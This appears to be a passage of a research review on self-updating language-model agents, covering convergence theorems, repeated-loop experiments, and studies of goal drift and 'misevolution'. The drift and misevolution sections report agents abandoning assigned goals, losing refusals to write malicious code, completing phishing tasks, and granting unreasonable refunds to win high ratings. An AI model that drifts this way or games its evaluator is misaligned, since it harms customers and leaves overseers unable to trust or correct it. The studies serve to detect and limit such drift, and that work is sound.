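Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour and its performance can converge at different times. Suppose the coding agent always moves leap-day renewals to 1 March, while the company changes its contracts every month for two years and then stops. The agent's behaviour has converged from the start, but its performance has not, because the same internal state leads to different results until the contracts stop changing. If they never stop, the distortion may never reach zero. Conversely, if every action earns the same reward, performance is constant even while the agent keeps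 changing its behaviour.

Both definitions are weaker than they may sound. The number of states needed to reproduce a bounded agent's behaviour is a whole number that never rises and is always at least one, so it eventually stops changing, and every bounded agent converges in this sense. Even an agent that alternates forever between two versions counts as converged, because two states are enough to reproduce it. A language-model agent has far too many possible states for anyone to compute either quantity directly, and Abel and colleagues leave efficient ways of estimating them to future work.

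### Theorems about agents with text memories

Several recent papers claim convergence for agents that learn through memory while their language model stays fixed. *Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) treats reading and writing memory as a form of policy iteration. The memory holds cases, each recording a situation, an action and its result. The agent picks a case, and the model acts with that case in its prompt. Writing the result to memory updates an estimate of how useful the case is, which corresponds to policy evaluation. Reading uses these estimates to pick better cases, which corresponds to policy improvement.

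The agent picks a case with probability proportional to the case's similarity to the current situation times e^(*Q*/*temperature*), where *Q* is the case's estimated value. For example, if the temperature is 0.25 and the agent is choosing between two equally similar cases with values of 0.8 and 0.3, it picks the higher-valued one 88% of the time. It can also pick an empty case and rely on the model alone.

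Wang proves that, with a fixed memory, this process converges to the best way of choosing among the stored cases, given a penalty for straying too far from choosing by similarity. A learning agent's memory changes, however. A second theorem allows for this if the memory changes ever more slowly relative to the value estimates and its contents eventually settle. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a developer would want to know. Agents that rewrite their notes after every episode don't meet the first condition, and nothing guarantees the second while their tasks keep changing.

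The strongest claim is that the agent approaches optimal behaviour as its memory grows. The theorem bounds the gap between its value and the best possible value by

2*R*/(1 − *γ*)² × (model error + retrieval error)

where *R* is the largest possible reward. The model error depends on the distance to the nearest stored case, and the retrieval error is the chance of picking a case that is too far away. With *R* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the first factor is 200. Since no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 in this setting, the bound is informative only if the two errors add up to less than 10%.

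Both errors must go to zero, which requires a stored case close to every possible situation. In a space of *d* dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest case takes about 2^*d* times as many cases, or roughly a thousand times as many for ten dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the model acts almost optimally whenever it is given a sufficiently similar case, even if that case records a failure. This is close to assuming that the model can solve any task when given a record of a similar situation. The assumption can fail when two situations look alike but need different actions, such as a yearly renewal and a monthly payment.

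*Memento-Skills* (2026) extends this argument to an agent that rewrites its skills, which are folders of instructions and code. It cites the theorem that assumes a fixed memory, although the agent normally revises a skill after each failure. On training questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 54.5% over three rounds of learning, with smaller gains in the later rounds. The paper interprets this slowdown as the convergence the theory predicts. But gains would also shrink if the agent solved the easier questions first, so the slowdown is weak evidence for the theory.

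How well the agent does on new questions depends heavily on whether its training covered similar ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, where questions fall into eight subjects, the agent scored 38.7%, compared with 17.9% for a version that couldn't improve its skills. On GAIA, where questions are more varied, its accuracy was 91.6% in training but 66.0% on the test, where the version without skill improvement scored 52.3%. The agent never used most of its learned skills on the GAIA test because no test question was similar enough to the ones it had trained on.

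Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, prove a bound on the agent's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best procedure in a chosen comparison class. Each procedure is evaluated on the history it would itself have produced, so it can't use notes that only the agent would have written. If the average regret per task falls to zero, the agent eventually does about as well as the best procedure in the class, even if its notes keep changing.

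The central assumption concerns how the agent finds useful new policies. Each attempt must succeed with at least some fixed probability *q*, however many earlier attempts have failed, and success means that the agent has checked the policy, kept it and can use it. After *k* attempts, the chance of having found nothing is at most (1 − *q*)^*k*. If the search delays *τ* tasks and *n* tasks follow it, it adds at most

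*τ* + *n*·(*d* + (1 − *q*)^*k*)

to the regret, where *d* is the remaining disadvantage per task even after a successful search. With *q* = 0.2, 20 attempts, 20 delayed tasks, 980 later ones and *d* = 0.02, this is about 51, on a scale where failing all 1,000 tasks would cost 1,000. Further terms cover the cost of learning which policy to use and any differences between the running agent and the idealised one. For the average regret to vanish over longer runs, the number of attempts must keep growing, *d* must go to zero, and the delays and other costs must grow more slowly than the number of tasks.

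The proof checker Lean has verified that all thirteen numbered results in the paper follow from their assumptions. Li and colleagues state that anyone applying the theorem must show that its assumptions hold for their own system. They do this for an agent they constructed, which faces *k*² + *k* tasks, and compare it with immediate repair and no reflection. With *k* = 30, the agent faces 930 tasks and its regret is at most 81, whereas an agent that never reflects has a regret of 930.

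Nobody has shown that a working language-model agent meets the assumption about *q*. An agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, so its chance of success can fall towards zero as failures accumulate. This seems to have happened with Reflexion in the simulated shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four unhelpful rounds. A developer could estimate *q* by letting the agent retry a sample of failed tasks, but the theorem requires the same minimum to hold for every search, including searches on kinds of task the sample missed.

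## What language-model loops do when repeated

Nobody can check whether a large language model satisfies the assumptions of the convergence theorems, but researchers can feed a model's output back to it many times and see how the text changes. Most of the loops they study are much simpler than an agent's, with one model repeatedly applying one instruction, such as "paraphrase this".

### Measuring a trajectory

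The simplest measure of change is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. A value of 0.05 means roughly one character in twenty changed. But edit distance doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a reversal of meaning, so other studies compute the cosine similarity between the versions' embeddings.

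Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret because embeddings of unrelated sentences often point in similar directions. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) therefore converts them to a scale fitted to human ratings of sentence pairs. Comparing each version with the previous one gives the size of the step, and comparing it with the first gives the distance from the start. Both are needed because a loop that takes small steps may stay near its starting point or move steadily away from it.

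### Paraphrase and negation

Tacheny ran two 50-step loops on the same small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model had to write a slightly more fluent sentence with exactly the same meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the text and then negate its main idea.

| Instruction | Similarity to previous version | Similarity to first version |
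|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.82 to 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Negate | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | mostly below 0.2 |

Tacheny concludes that the instruction determines whether the text settles into a stable region, as the paraphrases did, or keeps wandering, as the negations did.

However, the transcripts show that the paraphrases never stopped changing. After 50 steps the sentence had grown from 11 words to 27, and "generations" had become "time zones", even though the instruction was to preserve the meaning. The negations were more regular than the similarities suggest. From step 20 onwards, every even-numbered sentence describes reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed or ordered. Tacheny's method could not detect this alternation because it looked for stretches in which consecutive versions had a similarity of at least 0.8, and consecutive negations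 contradict each other. The experiment had one run per instruction, so it shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how common it is.

### Revising abstracts ten times

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference for ten rounds each, first at the default temperature and then at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable token.

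| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average change in the tenth round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 56% | 92% |

Most of the editing happened in the first few rounds. At the default temperature, the average edit distance in round *t*, counting from zero, closely followed

0.0585 · e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070

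This curve starts at 6.6%, falls to 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and levels off at a floor of 0.7%. The part above the floor shrinks to about 40% of its size each round. The floor consists of small changes, such as to punctuation and hyphens, and nearly disappears at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, 8% of the abstracts changed in the last round after coming back unchanged in an earlier one. A fully deterministic editor would have kept returning those abstracts unchanged, so some randomness must have remained.

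The prompt also encouraged the model to settle by limiting changes to those that brought a genuine improvement and instructing it to leave optimal sentences alone. A prompt that requires a change every time could produce a different curve.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the quality of three versions of each of ten abstracts and ranked the tenth revision best every time. The average conciseness score it gave rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after one revision and to 5.0 after ten. The second increase is surprisingly large, because the text changed little after the first revision or two at temperature 0. Gemini's judgments may reflect polish, and no human expert checked them.

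### Loops that settle into a cycle

When the instruction requires a change, a loop can settle into a cycle without its edits getting smaller. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds and found that each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again.

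They measured this with

*τ* = 1 − average edit distance between each version and the one two steps before

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A text that has stopped changing would also score 1, so the researchers compared every version with every other. Even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones.

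The researchers think the two-step cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that has to change the text and strongly prefers a few wordings will tend to go back. When the researchers also required each version to differ from the one two steps earlier, the loop settled into a three-step cycle. Alternating between four models or choosing among four prompts did not break the two-step cycle.

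The experiment may overstate how strong these cycles are in ordinary use. At each step the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which favours the model's usual wordings. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles.

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 improve the readability of 230 Java snippets over five rounds. The model restructured the code early on and then made fewer changes, even when the researchers had first replaced the names with meaningless ones or deleted the comments. But prompts that focused on naming could make it switch names back and forth.

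### What a fitted decay rate shows

The 40% in the abstract study doesn't establish a contraction rate. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, a related paper by Wu and colleagues that shares two researchers with the study, treats it as one and gets *ρ* = 0.397. But their caution that a single trajectory can't establish a contraction applies to this figure too.

Revision steps can shrink steadily without different texts converging on the same text. Suppose a text has two properties, its roughness *a* and its subject *b*, and each revision changes (*a*, *b*) to (0.4*a*, *b*). Each step is then 40% as large as the one before, which fits an exponential decay curve exactly, but two texts on different subjects stay just as far apart in *b* however many times they are revised. An editor should preserve this difference, since edited abstracts of 50 papers should still describe 50 different papers.

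The average also doesn't show how individual abstracts change. If 60% of the abstracts still changing stopped abruptly after each round, while the rest kept receiving edits of the same size, the average would also shrink to 40% of its previous value each round. The fitted rate is therefore a good summary of how quickly editing declines across a batch, but weak evidence about the mechanism.

Loops that start from the same prompt can end with different kinds of text. In Kaplanski (2026), *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, GPT-4o-mini ran in a loop for 30 steps, with each output added to a growing transcript. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of texts about 35% of the time.

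### Starting from different texts

Better evidence about different starting points comes from experiments modelled on the telephone game, in which each player passes on a message heard from the last. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line for each combination:

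final value = *I* + *s* · initial value

If the line also holds for later blocks of 50 steps and *s* is between −1 and 1, the property approaches an equilibrium of *I*/(1 − *s*). The strength of the pull is 1 − |*s*|. With *I* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the equilibrium is 4, but a text that starts at 10 would reach only 7 after 50 steps and 5.5 after 100. The estimated equilibrium can therefore be well outside the range of values observed in the experiment.

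Every combination had such an equilibrium. The pull toward it was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase", which leaves the model less freedom. It was also stronger for toxicity, which quickly fell to near zero, than for length. With the Llama 3 models, however, positivity split into two groups, which a single line with one equilibrium can't describe.

Results from the first step sometimes predicted later results poorly. On the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

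Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested convergence more directly with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran each through 100 chains of 100 steps. At each step, they asked the model to pass on the important parts. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the highest and lowest text shrank from 4.81 to 0.60, with all ten ending near 4.4. Tentative texts became more confident and confident ones less so. The texts that began as assertive still ended slightly higher, at 4.54 compared with 4.29.

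This is strong evidence that different starting points converge, but only in one property. All ten texts began with the same facts, so it also shows that a loop can settle at a level of confidence unrelated to the evidence.

### Programs that lose variety

A search for better programs needs new candidates, so settling early is a disadvantage. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid mutation for 300 steps without scoring them, so any loss of variety could come only from how the models changed the programs. They counted distinct programs and also distinct skeletons, which keep a program's control structure but ignore details such as whether it turns left or right.

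With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 differently worded prompts, 87% of 150 chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs. A conventional method, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with random code, visited about 143 skeletons and 270 programs per chain.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The prompt "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons per chain, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as the conventional method. Part of the gap between the model and the conventional method may therefore be due to the size of the changes the prompts asked for. But prompts with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results, so a developer can't reliably predict the outcome from the wording.

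Models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 skeletons in one chain. That comparison used only one chain per model and prompt. All the results come from one very small programming language and cover the form of the programs, not what they do.

### Loops with outside feedback

The main objection to applying these results to agents is that most of the loops have no environment, no task score and no memory beyond the current text. If repeated paraphrasing leads a coding agent to a bad repair, the agent gets a failed test as feedback. A search such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also gives its models logs of failed attempts and favours high-scoring versions, which may help it escape the repetitive patterns that Gurkan and colleagues found.

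The objection is much weaker for an agent that rewrites its own notes. Between episodes, the model often works from its earlier wording without new evidence about the old tasks, as in a telephone game. This may be partly why memories become less useful after many updates. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a news article through their chains, hedged statements were among the first to disappear. A coding agent's notes could lose the conditions on a rule in the same way.

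Wu and colleagues tested what outside feedback adds to closed loops. They had a model revise its repairs of two real software bugs for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests. The code settled at a pass rate of 14.3% for the first bug and 40.0% for the second. Generic feedback changed the code substantially but did not change the pass rates. Reports of specific errors raised the first bug's pass rate to 46.9%. For the second bug, these reports sometimes led to a complete repair and sometimes made the code worse. An explanation of the root cause led to a complete repair of the second bug in all five runs.

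The researchers chose these bugs partly because feedback made an informative difference, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about bugs in general. The experiment does show that code can be stable but wrong, and that a large change is not necessarily an improvement.

An environment and a score aren't always enough either. In another of their experiments, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and earned a reward only at the end. After 50,000 steps of training, none of five agents had learned to succeed, and another 100,000 steps made no difference, because the feedback contained almost no information about how to improve. Training on 1,000 examples from an expert didn't help, but 20,000 examples raised the success rate to 70%. It was still 66% after the agents went back to learning from the original reward.

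### Stopping when the edits become small

Wu, Xu and colleagues suggest stopping when two consecutive revisions each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. At the default temperature, this rule would have ended the average run after about four rounds instead of ten. Stopping early also makes broken code less likely, because Peitek and colleagues found that each round of refactoring had a small chance of breaking the program. If that chance were 1%, twenty rounds would break about 18% of programs.

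A loop that alternates between two versions may never trigger the stopping rule, because each edit stays large, so the harness should also compare each version with the one two steps earlier. The rule can also stop a loop that is still drifting slowly. Comparing the latest version with the first would show how far the loop has moved, but not whether the changes did any harm. Small edits can also matter a great deal. Changing "1 March" to "28 February" in a long document, for example, would fall well below the 2% threshold.

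A text can change little and still be wrong. In the news article that Ghafouri and Ferrara tested, only 8.8 of 26 facts on average remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the number hardly changed after that. The final text was still fairly close to the original, with a similarity of about 0.78, so comparing embeddings would hardly have shown that two-thirds of the facts were missing. Human readers rated text from such chains as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from it.

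A stopping rule can therefore save model calls that would probably change little, but the harness still needs to check the result separately. For the two software bugs, the harness could have used the saved calls to run tests and diagnose the failures.

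## How goals and safety behaviour drift

An agent can keep passing its tests while it changes in ways that no test covers. For example, a billing agent might stop asking before it charges a customer's card, or start granting every refund request. Within one episode, this can happen because the growing transcript starts to influence the agent more than its instructions do. Such drift ends with the episode, but drift that enters the agent's weights, notes, tools or workflow carries over to later episodes.

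### Drift within one transcript

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the transcript, gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. The stocks fell into two groups, so serving one goal meant neglecting the other.

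In some runs, the agent received news stories and emails from unhappy investors that favoured the other goal, but nobody explicitly told it to switch. In other runs, the system prompt instructed an agent with the emissions goal to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions.

The main score compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no earlier holdings:

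drift through action = share of money put into the right stocks in the baseline − the same share in the test run

If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much more of the final portfolio consists of stocks the agent should have sold. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over 20 runs. The researchers set negative values to zero before averaging, so chance alone can produce a small positive score.

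When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents under pressure had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, higher than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Describing the goal in the prompt as the agent's "one and only" goal removed nearly all of this drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager might well think that investors' complaints matter.

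Returning to the main goal after a long detour was harder, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, without added pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, including some with detours of 64 quarters (over 90,000 tokens), though in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action.

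To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single token repeated to the same total length. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. They then restored the detour but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents increasingly imitate their own earlier actions. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish and stops trading is also scored as having drifted, although it hasn't adopted another goal. Still, imitation would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, where errors in the history led to more errors.

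### Continuing another agent's drift

If agents imitate the actions in their transcript, they may do so even when a different model took those actions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two both with and without reasoning. All of these models stayed close to zero drift under 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal, while GPT-4o mini did not.

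The researchers then had each model take over a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude tended to recognise the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, the models took over ten quarters after GPT-4o mini should have switched back from a temporary goal that had lasted 32 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten quarters. The other models mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

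The pressure test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, and most models' results varied considerably between runs. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including current holdings, had to serve the goal.

A simpler test of obedience did not predict which models would resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it readily continued the drift of GPT-4o mini. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several tests.

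Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably after taking over a run under pressure. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The model's own values may also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), a study of agents that add features to software while observing a constraint, lists value alignment, pressure and accumulated context as three factors in drift.

 

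Agents routinely receive transcripts of earlier work. A developer may switch to a newer model halfway through a project, or a memory system may store whole transcripts as examples for later episodes. Stored transcripts can carry drift from one episode into the agent's persistent state.

### Drift through persistent updates

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects of self-updating, which they call misevolution, in each part of an agent's persistent state. The table gives one result for each part, in percent, with higher figures being safer:

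| What the agent updates | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Qwen2.5-7B) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to adopt infected software | not measured | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

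The test of weight updates used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results of running the code. Safety fell in all four models on all three general safety benchmarks. Refusals to write malicious code fell most, from 31.3% to 0.6% in one coding model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in another. In a separate 200-step run, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered about 72% of the loss shown in the table.

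A computer-operating agent that trained on its own failures also became less safe overall. It completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks after training, up from 39.5%. The figure rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. However, these two categories seem to contain only about ten tasks each.

In a test of drift through memory, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and drew strategies from them. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and the share of these requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently restored only 28% of the lost refusals.

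Memory could also teach an agent to please its evaluator at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with memories of past actions and their ratings. Models given these memories chose harmful actions in 71.8% of cases on average, while models without them never did. The same kind of reminder reduced the figure to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the result shows how such memories can affect an agent, but not how often agents form them. In a simulation where the agent built its own memory, its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

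The tool experiments had no measurement from before the updates. In one, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task where the archive might be malicious. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. The experiment had no comparison in which agents wrote each tool afresh, so we can't tell how much of this came from reusing the tool and how much from a general tendency to write insecure code. In the other, agents had to package public software into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. Prompting the agents to check for danger made them refuse much more often, but they still accepted nearly a third of the infected projects.

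An optimiser refined a system's workflow for solving programming problems over 20 iterations. The final workflow made three attempts and had a model select from them. When someone requested malicious code, the selection step could favour the most detailed attempt, which was also the most dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to that step recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

### How selecting for usefulness erodes safety

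None of these methods aimed to make the agent less safe. They kept what helped with the task, and the evaluator ignored everything else. A result from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, shows when this does damage. Let *s* be the safety of a possible response and *w* the weight that training gives it because of its success. Their derivation implies that

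change in average safety = Cov(*s*, *w*) / average of *w*

The covariance, Cov, is negative if less safe responses tend to succeed more often, positive if safer ones do, and zero if safety and success are unrelated. The same arithmetic applies to choosing among self-updates, where *w* is the chance that the evaluator accepts an update.

Suppose 90% of the billing agent's candidate updates keep the step in which it asks before charging a card, and 10% drop it. The evaluator counts only finished tasks. It accepts 50% of the updates that keep the step and 60% of those that drop it, because an agent that doesn't wait for an answer finishes more often. After one round, 88% of the accepted updates still keep the step. If each new set of candidates resembles the last accepted set, the share falls to 59% after ten rounds and 19% after twenty. The evaluator records only the rising completion rate.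 The share would stay at 90% on average if the acceptance rates were equal, and would rise if asking first prevented failures that the evaluator counted.

Chen and colleagues describe this kind of selection as a possible mechanism of drift, but they stress that usefulness and safety don't have to conflict. They would let an agent turn one success into a general rule only if someone has authorised the wider use, the safety conditions still hold in the new setting, the agent hasn't discarded evidence against the rule, and the rule's later effects can still be traced. They also separate permission to store information from permission to act on it. For example, the billing agent may record that one customer asked to skip a confirmation, but that doesn't permit it to skip confirmations for everyone.

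### Replications and counter-evidence

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect of memory in seven models. They built memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave the agents harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks they carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. On a set of browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In longer runs with ReasoningBank, the share rose early and never returned to its starting level.

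GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with memories from ReasoningBank, but 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so the longer prompt was not the cause. They attribute the effect to what the memories contain, since a record of completed tasks shows an agent how to proceed but not when to stop. Adding examples of refusals reduced the effect, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

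Some of the apparent loss of safety came from the agent becoming more competent. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the main reason was that memory had corrected the agent's output format, so the agent could complete a harmful task it had previously failed at.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-updating agent with a copy that could not update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.6 Luna. After updating, they completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed copies, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests. The fixed copies failed none, largely because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed copy would pass and the updated agent would fail.

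Counting every test tried during the search gives a fairer comparison. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed copies failed 833 (24%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, but only the fixed copy failed in 242, so updating sometimes coincided with safer behaviour. These figures may still exaggerate the difference in ordinary use, because the search was steering towards failures.

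Updates to tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the selected tests, at 56%, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. A monitor that read Kimi's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked least well for tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even when the code is faulty.

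The main counter-evidence comes from updates to model weights. Cho and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, with rewards based on checkable answers. The average rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points, whereas it rose by 24.8 points in two models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning instead. This fits their formula, because solving an arithmetic problem has little to do with refusing a dangerous request.

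Some losses don't show up in the average, however. On the largest set of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for one 32-billion-parameter model, but fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for a smaller mathematics model. The overall result also seems to conflict with the decline under Absolute Zero, which used checkable rewards too. Absolute Zero invents its own problems, whereas Cho and colleagues trained on existing ones, penalised movement away from the original model and stopped early. Any of these differences could matter, but checkable rewards alone don't guarantee that a model stays safe.

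*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes limiting how much the parts of a network that support safe behaviour can change, while leaving the rest free to learn. In its experiments, this worked substantially better than explicit supervision.

### Telling drift from learning

The billing agent should change its rule when the company's contracts change, so a departure from its original behaviour doesn't by itself show drift. To detect drift, someone has to state beforehand what should stay constant.

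Whether an agent counts as having drifted can depend on which goal it is judged against. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, the goal in the system prompt changed from maximising profits to minimising emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning carried on maximising profits, so they were perfectly stable by the original goal but failed to follow their current instructions. A drift score also measures departure from an assigned goal that may itself be bad. In the emergency department, an agent that drifted from ranking patients by insurance put the sickest first, which many people would prefer.

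A developer could let the billing agent's date rules change with the contracts, but require the agent always to ask before charging a card and never to reveal one customer's data to another. Each fixed property needs a test, an acceptable range and a named person who can change it. The range should have upper and lower limits, because an agent that starts refusing harmless requests has drifted too. Shao and colleagues recommend human review of any attempt to change an agent's fundamental goals or safety constraints.

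Evaluators should compare each updated agent with the original as well as the previous version, because thirty updates that each lower the safety score by a tolerable one point lower it by thirty points in total. Running an unmodified copy on the same tasks, as Das and colleagues did, also helps to separate the effect of updating from the effect of harder tasks. Identifying which update was responsible would require a copy that differs only in that update.

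A list of fixed properties covers only what its author thought of, and the tests can also change. Chen and colleagues point to the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent. Even a complete record of the system's accepted updates might not reveal drift, because the standard for accepting them may have changed.

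## Proving that an update is an improvement

Unlike a test, a proof covers every case its statement describes, including rare ones that nobody thought to try. In a formal proof, every line either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a short program can check the whole argument. An agent could therefore keep an update only after proving that it helps.

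### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, called a Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility usually means the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, taking into account the resources that computing uses.

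The initial code has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning method, interacts with the environment, while a proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The searcher's axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what actions cost and earn, how the environment may respond and how to calculate utility. They also describe the machine's initial code, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

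The searcher generates candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines or recording something it has observed in its own memory, so no invalid step can get in. The search succeeds when it reaches a line of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of switching to the rewrite at time *t* > utility of continuing with the current code at time *t*

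The time *t* lies slightly in the future because the final checks take time. When it arrives, the machine hands control to the rewrite.

Continuing with the current code includes continuing to search. The right-hand side therefore already counts any better rewrite the machine would find later, and if waiting for one were worth more, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative. (Strictly, the axioms also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware or the environment wrongly.)

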